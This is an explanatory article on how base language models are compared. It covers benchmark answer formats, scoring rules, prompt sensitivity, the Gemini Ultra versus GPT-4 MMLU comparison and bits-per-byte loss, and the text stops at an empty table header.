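# Comparing base models fairly: benchmark scores, held-out text and the limits of internal tests

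## Base models and what a comparison between them claims

A base model is a large language model at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict text. It has not had the further training that makes an assistant. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on models that began this way, though few people outside the companies ever use the base models themselves. Developers compare base models while they build them and again when they announce them. Most comparisons use scores on sets of questions, called benchmarks, or a measure of how well each model predicts text it has not seen.

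### From tokens to a base model

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce writing, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, as explained in the guidebook by Open Evals, an evaluation team at the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

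The same probabilities can also be used to test the model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the next word in the text, "chocolate". The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over a whole text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

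Companies keep the training details of most commercial models secret. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the full training process for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic documents and code. In mid-training, the models were trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a large share of mathematics problems, code, question-answer pairs and examples of instructions. Ai2 then used a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the models to handle long documents. This completed the base models. In post-training, Ai2 trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which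 rewards answers that pass a check. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

The point at which pretraining ends depends partly on labelling. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes specialized data with general data. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and lists preparation for post-training among mid-training's purposes. Developers use "base model" for weights from either before or after mid-training.

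Pretraining teaches a base model only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may write "Lima", or it may write four more quiz questions, since pages with one such question often contain others. Asked to summarize an article, it may continue the article instead. Testers therefore use a few-shot prompt, which gives several solved examples in a fixed layout, then the new question in the same layout with the answer left blank. The most likely continuation is then an answer. Some recent base models will follow simple requests because of mid-training on instruction data, but testers can't rely on this.

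### Why developers compare base models

Developers make most comparisons internally. To find out whether a new data mix or architecture helps, a developer trains one model with the change and one without, and tests both. Pretraining consumed over 90% of the computing in Ai2's project, so a mistake at full size wastes a lot of computing, and Ettinger and colleagues chose their data mix with the help of many tiny models of 30 million parameters each. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for a public version of such experiments. The new architecture and its baseline must share training data, tokenizer and validation text, so that a difference in the result has few possible causes. A comparison with a competitor's model has none of these controls, because the two models differ in nearly everything.

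Developers also compare base models to decide which checkpoint (saved set of weights) to build on. Ai2 did two mid-training runs in parallel, merged models and used evaluations to choose a final one. Outside companies make a similar choice when they look for an open model to train further.

Developers also announce comparisons publicly to show customers and investors where they stand. In September 2026 the startup Magic reported that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese base model, with about one fiftieth of the computation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost of that training run at roughly half a million dollars. For a company without a giant computing cluster, such a claim is a large part of the reason to take it seriously.

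The newest use is to track the pace of AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and published figures for OpenAI's own models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss in those figures had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and counts it as a feature of the measure that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross agreed limits on loss and other measurements until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, so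 a flawed comparison would do more harm than a misleading advertisement.

### The six parts of a comparison

Suppose a company announces that its model matches model X. That claim depends on six choices the company made but left out of the announcement: a checkpoint of each model, a set of test items, a prompt, a scoring rule, the software that computed the probabilities, and a summary statistic.

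The choice of checkpoint alone can decide which base model scores higher. Wang and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters, one on the Qwen3.5 architecture and one on that of OLMo3. After a short mid-training stage, the first model's average benchmark score rose from 27.9 to 46.3 and the second's from 26.2 to 40.5. (The testers also raised the limit on input length between the two measurements, so mid-training may not account for the whole gain.) A company that compares its own mid-trained checkpoint with a version of X from before mid-training would get a similar advantage without a better recipe. X may also exist in several versions. ByteDance released two base models under nearly the same name, one with synthetic instruction data in its pretraining and one without. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ByteDance Seed's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* lists 81.7 for the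 version with that data and 61.3 for the other.

The choice of fair test items is just as unsettled. Ettinger and colleagues compared the larger Olmo 3 base model with Qwen 2.5 32B, a base model from Alibaba. Olmo led by 79.8 to 68.5 on mostly short-answer questions, but trailed by 74.5 to 82.2 on multiple-choice science and by 39.7 to 48.3 on code. Depending on which scores they chose, someone announcing the results could report that Olmo was ahead, behind or, on mathematics, nearly level (61.9 to 64.7).

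Small details of the prompt affect a model's score, including the number of solved examples, their wording and the placement of line breaks. Open Evals warns that some base models, including Google's Gemma, are extremely sensitive to whether the input begins with a special start-of-text token. If the company settled on its prompt while testing its own model, the prompt suits that model but may not suit X.

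The scoring rule determines what counts as a right answer. A tester can read what the model writes, or offer several answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Ai2 did both with CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when it had to write the answer and 95.8 on a multiple-choice version; the larger Olmo 3 scored 74.1 and 96.4. Gemma seems barely able to read on the written test, but it nearly matches Olmo on the multiple-choice version.

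The same weights should in principle give the same probabilities everywhere, but programs for running models contain bugs. Magic ran its rivals' models in two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found faults in some of their components. It then had Fireworks, a firm that runs models for customers, check the baseline numbers on separate software. A company doesn't have much incentive to take this sensible precaution, because its engineers will look for a bug when their own model scores badly but can mistake a rival's low score for success.

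A comparison also depends on the summary statistic, usually an average over many tests, and on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between the more common answer and the less common one, and they kept a noisy code test out of the average. Wang and colleagues left all code tests out of their average. These choices are defensible, but they affect the result. A claim that one model "matches" another also needs a margin, since a gap of two points may be a tie or a loss depending on how much the scores vary by chance.

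Together these choices can produce gaps far larger than any plausible difference between the models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, ByteDance reports about 90 for both versions of its model. Ettinger and colleagues list a "Seed 36B", apparently one of those two versions, at 26.9. Their table also ranks it first of twelve models on code, so broken weights are an unlikely cause. An unsuitable prompt, or a scoring rule that failed to find the model's answers, would explain the gap better than an inability to do arithmetic. The GSM8K score of Qwen 2.5 32B also varies, though less. It is 81.1 in Ai2's table and appears as both 87.5 and 92.9 in ByteDance's.

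### Three claims in the same sentence

Even with all six parts disclosed, "our model matches model X" can mean that the first model scores at least as high as X on a test, predicts text at least as well, or is as good a starting point for post-training.

The narrowest kind of claim is about a test score. Open Evals advises developers to say that a model is best on particular samples of a particular task, which they hope stand for a broader ability. Magic's headline claim is about how well its model predicts text, which is different from how many questions it answers correctly. The company measured loss in bits per byte, a unit that accounts for different tokenizers. Its matching run equalled DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code (0.202 each), did slightly worse on recent research papers, and did better on worked mathematics.

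A model's text prediction and its test scores may not improve together. Wang and colleagues tried eleven settings for the same pretraining run and found the lowest loss at one and the highest average score at another. This is weak evidence of a conflict, since the two average scores were 27.9 and 28.0. Their mid-training results are stronger evidence, because multiple-choice scores jumped while a score closer to text prediction fell. The Qwen3.5-style model rose from 26.5 to 67.2 on ARC, a school science test, but dropped from 60.3 to 57.2 on LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage and so is close to the model's original task of predicting text.

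The claim about a starting point matters most to a company planning a product, and it is the hardest to check. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the goal as a formula, in which the methods for pretraining, mid-training and post-training are chosen together to make the final model score as high as possible. On that view, the base model's own score has no value in itself. Developers normally shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of pretraining. The paper reports that leaving it high gives a better model after fine-tuning on example answers. Ai2 judged its candidate mid-training mixes on both the quality of the base model and what its researchers call "post-trainability". ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* explains that instruction data in pretraining raises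 most benchmark scores but may affect research on post-training, so the company released a version without it.

To test the claim directly, someone would have to post-train both base models and compare the results. Ettinger and colleagues had to search by experiment for the best post-training settings for a given base model, so using the same recipe for both could favour whichever model it happened to fit.

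Post-training can also outweigh the differences between base models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that finished open models improve by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, when the loss of the base model stays the same. That is about half the pace of the best open models overall. Two companies with equal base models could therefore sell products of very different strength.

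### Open and closed weights

Ivanov could make that estimate because the developers had released the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run an open base model, read off the probability it gives to any text, and make the six choices again for themselves. Ivanov scored the base models behind 19 reasoning models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on the same web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the machine. Ai2 also publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can search for test questions that the model saw in training. Some releases are less complete. Alibaba, for example, published the finished Qwen 3 32B without its base model, and the Qwen entry in Ai2's table of large base models comes from the older 2.5 generation.

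Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not released the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT. Customers can use only the post-trained versions, through interfaces that do not return token probabilities, which Open Evals notes is true of most such services. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the base models' loss or give them few-shot tests. Magic compared itself with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and NVIDIA, whose weights it could download. For Meta's Muse Spark, it had to rely on a published efficiency gain of 3.3 times over Moonshot's Kimi K2. OpenAI's published losses are even harder to check, because outsiders have neither the models nor the test text, which comes from OpenAI's own codebase.

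## How a benchmark question is put to a base model and scored

A tester who has a base model's weights still has to decide how to ask it a question. Most benchmarks for base models are multiple-choice, and testers score them in three main ways. They can compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer, compare the probabilities it gives to each answer's letter, or have the model write a response and search that for an answer. Changing the method can change a model's score by more than 30 points, and no method is best for every test.

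### Scoring the text of each answer

A benchmark question might be "What gives a carrot its orange colour?", with four options: sugar, beta-carotene, the colour of the soil, and iron. In the cloze format, the software builds four texts, each consisting of the question, the word "Answer:" and only one of the options, and runs the model on each. For each text, it looks up the probability of every token in the option, given the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms to get the log-probability of the whole option. The software takes the option with the best score as the model's answer.

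*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, where it gave much better results. It suits models trained only to continue text, but it doesn't work for every question. An answer such as "None of the above" is meaningless when the model hasn't been shown the other answers.

The software also needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths, and testers have used four. In these rules, *q* is the prompt containing the question, *a* is an option, and P(*a* | *q*) is the probability the model gives to *a* after *q*.

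- Raw: ln P(*a* | *q*)
- Per token: ln P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- Per character: ln P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of characters in *a*
- Unconditional: ln P(*a* | *q*) − ln P(*a* | *u*), where *u* is the word "Answer:" with no question before it

The raw rule favours short answers, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters offsets this. The unconditional rule measures how much more likely the question makes the option, which helps when the right answer is a rare phrase.

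With some invented log-probabilities, the carrot question comes out as follows. The character counts include the space before the answer.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Raw | Per token | Per character | Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | 1 | 6 | **−4.2** | −4.20 | −0.70 | −8.2 | 4.0 |
| beta-carotene | 4 | 14 | −5.6 | **−1.40** | −0.40 | −16.6 | **11.0** |
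| the colour of the soil | 5 | 23 | −8.0 | −1.60 | **−0.35** | −15.0 | 7.0 |
| iron | 1 | 5 | −5.0 | −5.00 | −1.00 | −8.5 | 3.5 |

The raw rule picks sugar and the per-character rule picks the soil, which are both wrong. The other two rules pick beta-carotene, the right answer, using the same probabilities from the same model.

EleutherAI, the non-profit behind a widely used evaluation harness, has favoured dividing by characters, arguing that token counts depend on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues reply that the scores are only used to rank options within one model, so differences between tokenizers shouldn't matter. That is mostly right, but the tokenizer can still change which option wins. If it split "beta-carotene" into three tokens instead of four, at the same total probability, the per-token score would fall to −1.87 and the soil option would win. Gu and colleagues also point out that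 dividing by characters shifts the balance between the answers to yes-or-no questions merely because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

To choose among the rules, Gu and colleagues tried all four on 15 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten multiple-choice tests. The best rule depended much more on the test than on the model. On OpenBookQA, a science test whose answers are often unusual phrases, the unconditional rule gave the highest score for all 15 models. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, dividing by the number of characters did. They therefore fixed one rule for each test. On average, this lowered a model's score by about a point at most, compared with using whichever rule gave that model its highest score.

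### Scoring the letter

In the letter format, the prompt contains the question, then the options labelled A to D, then "Answer:". The software compares the probabilities of the four letters, each a single token, so the length of the answers no longer matters. Small details such as spacing still matter, because most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list so that it is the same token as the letter the model has to produce.

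To do well in this format, a model must know the answer, find it in the list and connect it with its letter. A small model, or a large one early in training, may have the knowledge without the other two skills. It may then spread its probability over the letters almost at random, or always give B the most. Since test-makers place the right answers about equally often under each letter, it will score about 25% on four-option questions either way.

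Models learn to answer by letter during training. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, one of Ai2's earlier models, on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Its letter scores stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores were already informative. Later the letter scores overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4 with letters and 42.4 in the cloze format.

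Smaller models show the same problem. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), an account of a competition to design better tests for early training, describes models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters over their first 200 billion tokens. Their scores on standard MMLU stayed near chance, and a larger model did not reliably beat a smaller one. A cloze version of the same questions gave informative learning curves at all three sizes. One winning team also replaced right-or-wrong marking with a margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones, so that a model's score rises as it becomes more certain of the right answer.

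Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured this noise in *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results*. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if scores rise at every later checkpoint and 0 if scores and training time are unrelated. For a 1-billion-parameter model, switching from letters to cloze raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.85 on MMLU, and from 0.38 to 0.78 on a harder version, MMLU-Pro. But the letter format did better on a Chinese knowledge test, where the correlation for their 2-billion-parameter model was 0.94 with letters and 0.89 without them.

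All this causes trouble in a table of both small and large models. These are some of the scores Gu and colleagues measured on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science test ARC.

| Base model | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 |
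| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 |

The first three models score about the same with letters alone, although their cloze scores span 18 points. StableLM 2 scores nearly twice as high as Falcon with letters but slightly lower in the cloze format. Falcon has over four times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't determine when a model learns to use the letters.

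The cloze format has the opposite fault of narrowing the differences between strong models' scores. Llama 3 70B misses 31% of the questions in the cloze format and only 6% with letters. The format can also change how models rank. Mistral 7B scores higher than Llama 3 8B in the cloze format but lower with letters.

The worst tables use different formats for different rows without saying so. The larger Llama 2 model beats the smaller by 2 points in the cloze format and by 15 with letters. The gap would be 4 points if the larger model were scored by cloze and the smaller by letters, and 13 if the formats were swapped. Such mixtures have appeared in print. Meta reported 78.6 for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot" ARC-Challenge, meaning a prompt with 25 solved examples, while a public leaderboard reported 60.2 under the same description. Meta had used letters and the leaderboard had used cloze. Llama 3 8B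 was about level with Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard, where the older model scored 59.4, but 11 points ahead of it by Meta's method.

### Letting the model write its answer

Many questions, especially in mathematics, come without options, so the model has to write its own answer. The tester gives the model a few-shot prompt, lets it generate tokens until a stopping point, uses a program to extract a number or phrase by a fixed rule, and compares this with the answer key. Any of these steps can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

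Base models in particular may not stop after answering the question, and may go on to invent and solve others. If the scoring program takes the last number in the output as the answer, it will then mark the answer to an invented question.

Luan and colleagues designed a prompt to prevent this, as part of a method they named BOSE. Each solved example begins with "Problem:", followed by "Solution: let's think step by step", the worked steps, and a last sentence that gives the answer inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The new problem follows in the same layout with the solution left blank. The software ends the output as soon as the model writes "Problem:" again, and the extraction program only has to look inside the box. (For multiple-choice questions, BOSE simply uses the cloze format.)

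Testers can also use generation for multiple-choice questions, by asking the model to write a letter. This is stricter than comparing the probabilities of the four letters, because a model whose most likely next token is some other word gets the question wrong, even if it ranks the correct letter above the other three. Generation also works with models whose owners don't reveal probabilities, which is why Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, switched to it when they retested 25 models at Stanford, with five solved examples per subject.

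Even so, they could not treat every model alike. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter", and Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that were not laid out as a conversation. All eight closed models in the study scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported. Of the 17 open models, 16 scored within 2 points of the developer's figure, some above it and some below. The closed models' developers may have chosen prompts that produced higher scores, but a plain few-shot prompt may also suit those models less well because they had been through post-training.

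*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties, offers the same questions in a cloze version for models with pretraining only and a written version for instruction-tuned models. This is a reasonable solution as long as nobody compares scores from one version with scores from the other.

### LLaMA-65B's three scores on MMLU

These technicalities can affect scores substantially. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU in Hugging Face's ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, than in Meta's own paper. In a thread titled *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a tokenization fault in the leaderboard's software and called the evaluation unfair to LLaMA.

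To investigate, Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs all meant to measure MMLU. One came from the test's creators, one came from Stanford's HELM project, and the third was EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, shown here as percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
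|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 8 points higher than Falcon-40B in the test creators' original program, but 4 points lower in the harness. Anyone choosing between the two from the leaderboard, which used the harness, would have picked the model that scored lower in the original program.

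The three programs used the same questions and the same five solved examples, but slightly different prompts. For instance, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". They also scored the answers differently. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the model to write the right letter. The harness showed the options but compared the probabilities of whole answers, each with the letter and the text after it.

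Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so its figures can't establish which caused the difference. The scoring is the more likely cause, because the original program and HELM also used different prompts, yet their scores agreed to within about 2.5 points on every model. The harness also changed the scores as one would expect from a method halfway to the cloze format. It raised the scores of models that were near chance when answering with letters and lowered the scores of those that had mastered letters, which narrowed the gap between the top and bottom scores from 38 points to 19.

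Volunteers changed the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began recalculating the whole leaderboard. This made the scores comparable with those in Meta's paper again, but it did not prove that comparing letters is the best way to measure knowledge. Hugging Face worried that restricting a weak model to four letters might help it too much.

### Wording, examples and instructions

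Two testers who agree on the format and the scoring rule can still differ in whether they write "Q:" or "Question:", whether they put a full stop or a bracket after the letter A, and which solved examples they choose. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that such changes, which don't alter a prompt's meaning, still affected scores in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning. Gu and colleagues cite the work for accuracy differences of up to 80% on a single task.

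A more troubling finding for comparisons was that testers can infer little about whether a layout will help one model from whether it helped another. If a bad layout lowered every model's score by the same 5 points, the ranking would not change. Because the effect differs between models, using one arbitrary layout for all of them can favour one by accident. Sclar and colleagues proposed FormatSpread, a procedure that tries a sample of plausible layouts and reports the range of scores.

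Later results suggest that the danger is smaller when the tester keeps to natural prompts. Gu and colleagues ran five base models on three tests, using their standard prompt and three variations. One variation changed the separators and the wording, one replaced three of the five solved examples, and one did both. The average score over all four prompts was usually less than one point from the standard score, and never more than 1.4 points from it. Only one pair of models changed places. On the easier part of ARC, Gemma 2 2B was 0.3 points ahead of Llama 2 7B with the standard prompt and 1.6 points behind with the prompt that combined both changes. So a careful choice of prompt seems to remove most of the variation, but not enough to reliably rank models whose scores are close. The sample was small, and all three tests were multiple-choice.

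Scores for written answers depend much more on the prompt, especially when it addresses a base model as though it were an assistant. Luan and colleagues compared several prompts on five mathematics tests and one logical reasoning test. One prompt, of the kind used with finished models, told the model that it was an expert and asked it to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. They tried this prompt with and without solved examples, and compared it with the BOSE prompt. The figures are averages over the six tests.

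| Base model | Instruction, no examples | Instruction with examples | BOSE prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 44.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 60.5 |

The small Qwen model beats a Llama model ten times its size by 38 points with the bare instruction, but by only 6 with the BOSE prompt. Most of the 38-point gap came from how well the two models respond to instructions, an ability a base model isn't supposed to need. Qwen's base models may have seen a lot of instruction-like text in training, though Luan and colleagues didn't test that.

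Adding solved examples to the instruction raised the averages of the Llama and Gemma models but lowered both Qwen averages, the larger model's by 22 points. The BOSE prompt gave the best score in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and test, and seven of the eight exceptions involved Qwen. On one set of harder mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B scored 36.0 with the instruction alone and 29.0 with the BOSE prompt. Using BOSE for every model would be fairer to Llama and Gemma than using the instruction alone, but would put Qwen at a slight disadvantage.

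### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023 Google announced its Gemini models with a comparison that became a standard example of mismatched prompts. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported that the largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the test's creators put at 89.8%. They credited a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully about difficult questions. On its Gemini web page, Google compared the 90.0% with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, a score OpenAI had reported using an ordinary prompt with five solved examples. Google noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

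Google's new approach took a lot of computation because Gemini Ultra wrote 32 answers to each question, each with its reasoning (a chain of thought). If enough of the 32 agreed, the software took the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of questions.

The company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), includes the missing figures. With five solved examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. With the 32-sample method, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3%. Each model led by about 2.7 points under one of the methods, but the web page compared Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one. Mai and Liang later wrote that this "was not a controlled comparison".

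An appendix to the report makes the result look even narrower. Without any reasoning, the two models were almost level in Google's own tests, at 84.0% for Gemini Ultra and 84.2% for GPT-4. With the 32 reasoned answers but no fallback, Gemini Ultra reached only 85.0%, while GPT-4 had already made its full gain. Gemini Ultra went ahead only when Google added the fallback rule, which raised its score by 5 points and left GPT-4's unchanged. The rule may have brought out a real ability in Gemini, but Google invented it while testing its own model, and nobody searched as hard for a method that would suit GPT-4.

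Prompting for long reasoning is less useful with base models, at least those of 2024. Gu and colleagues found that asking for a chain of thought on MMLU helped instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but slightly lowered the scores of the corresponding base model.

### One format for all, or each model's best

To compare models fairly, a tester can give every model the same format or give each model the format in which it does best. Gu and colleagues adopted a restricted form of the second rule for their standard. They run every model on every test in both the cloze and letter formats, with fixed prompts, and keep the higher score.

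There is a strong case against using a single format for varied tests. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 base and non-base models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Without solved examples, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% in the cloze format on ARC-Challenge, but 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in the cloze format on HellaSwag. Showing the options helps when the model has to compare them, but hurts when it has to continue a passage. Solved examples narrowed these gaps, but even ten often failed to close them.

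A tester could choose one format for each test and use it for all models. That works when all the models are strong, but small models will score poorly in the letter format even on facts they have learned. The letter format also favours developers whose training data contained many lettered questions, since their models will have learned the layout as well as the facts. The cloze format avoids that advantage, but on a test like ARC-Challenge it understates the difference between a good model and a very good one.

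The best-of-both rule mostly fixes this. It gives Falcon 7B credit for its knowledge and lets Llama 3 70B show its full strength. But it does not treat all models equally. The ones that gain most are in the middle, good at letters on some tests and at cloze on others. Averaged over ten tests, OLMo-7B-0424 scored 68.9 with letters, 68.0 in the cloze format and 75.5 when it could use the better format on each test. Llama 2 13B went from 67.8 and 71.4 to 74.0. So Llama 2 led by 3.4 points with cloze alone, and OLMo led by 1.5 under the rule that Gu and colleagues chose. (Most of them worked at Ai2, which makes OLMo, though they give good reasons for the rule that have nothing to do with this pair.)

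Taking the higher of two scores also gives a model some credit for luck. Pythia 1B scored 56.8 and 56.6 on BoolQ in the two formats, so its score under this rule is 56.8. The effect is small when there are only two fixed formats and each score is averaged over a whole test. It grows as testers try more prompts and have more freedom to choose them.

Lee and colleagues went much further by choosing a format for each question, using a small classifier trained to predict which format a given model would do better in. They reported large gains on some tests. Qwen3 0.6B's score on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, rose by 28 points to 81.2%. They conclude that scores from fixed formats are often too low to reflect what models can do.

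That gain is too large to accept as hidden ability. As described, the classifier received the question, the options and the position of the right answer. It could therefore learn that a model tends to choose A, then use the letter format for questions where A is correct and the cloze format for the rest. This would raise the score without any change in the model's ability. If a model guesses independently in each format, at least one of its two guesses at a two-option question will be right 75% of the time, so a selector with the answer key could raise its score from 50% to as much as 75%. The simple comparison of the letter and cloze formats does not have this problem, and is the more useful part of the work.

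When Lee and colleagues instead trained the classifier on people's judgements of which format suited a question, most scores fell, including by 8 points on MMLU and 17 on OpenBookQA. A tester's intuition is therefore a poor guide to the right format, and it is safer to measure scores in both.

The best-of-both rule seems the better choice for testing a claim that one base model knows as much as another, provided that the tester fixes a short list of formats in advance, runs both models on all of them and publishes every score. Under that rule, Google could fairly have compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 87.3%, but only if it had chosen the 32-sample method before seeing which model it helped. A single format makes more sense for a claim about how a model will perform in one particular product, because the product will use only one. A developer follows neither rule if it tries twenty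 prompts on its own model and takes the rival's score from a published table.

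## Comparing models by how well they predict unseen text

A tester can avoid the problems with answer formats by measuring how well each model predicts text that neither saw in training. The tester runs both models over the text and compares the probabilities they gave to each token that actually came next. This requires no questions, answer options or rule for finding an answer in the output. It does require a unit that allows fair comparison between different tokenizers, and text that favours neither model, which is harder to find.

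### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Loss is the average penalty per token, measured in nats when testers use natural logarithms. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.60 nats is a perplexity of about 1.82, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among 1.82 equally likely tokens. Each number can be calculated from the other, and people often call either one "perplexity".

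With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that if a model gives a token the probability *p*, a program can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits, and anyone with the same model can decode it. The sum over all the tokens is the size of the compressed text, and arithmetic coding, a standard method, gets within a couple of bits of that size on long texts. A model that predicts better therefore makes smaller files. Pachocki's proposal for a shared measure starts from the same equivalence between prediction and compression.

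Loss per token has a serious defect for comparisons, because tokens differ in length from one tokenizer to another. One tokenizer may treat "unbelievable" as a single token while another cuts it into three pieces, of which the last two are easy to guess. The total penalty for the word could be the same in both models, but the second model divides it by three. Bits per byte divides by the length of the text instead:

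bits per byte = (loss in nats × tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × bytes)

Multiplying the loss by the number of tokens gives the total penalty, and dividing that by ln 2 converts it to bits. The number of bytes is the stored size of the text, about one byte per character in English, and is the same for every model.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.60 nats per token and averages 3.0 bytes per token, while model B has a loss of 0.66 nats per token and averages 3.4 bytes per token.

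- Model A: 0.60 ÷ (0.693 × 3.0) = 0.289 bits per byte
- Model B: 0.66 ÷ (0.693 × 3.4) = 0.280 bits per byte

B has a 10% higher loss per token but predicts the text about 3% better. It could compress a million-byte file to about 35,000 bytes, compared with 36,000 for A.

Bits per byte allows comparisons between models on the same text, but not between texts. A Russian letter takes two bytes and an English letter one, so a model that predicts letters equally well in both languages will seem twice as good at Russian.

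### The size of the tokenizer effect

Taylor and McCoy, who proposed a measure called the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, tested 18 open models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The Llama 3 tokenizer split the text into 288,768 tokens and the Mixtral tokenizer into 328,704, 13.8% more. They raised each model's perplexity to the power of its own token count divided by Llama 3's, which gives the perplexity the model would have had if its total penalty had been spread over Llama 3's tokens. This ranks models exactly as bits per byte would, because it divides every model's total by the same number.

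| Model | Tokens | Perplexity per own token | Perplexity per Llama 3 token |
|---|---|---|---|
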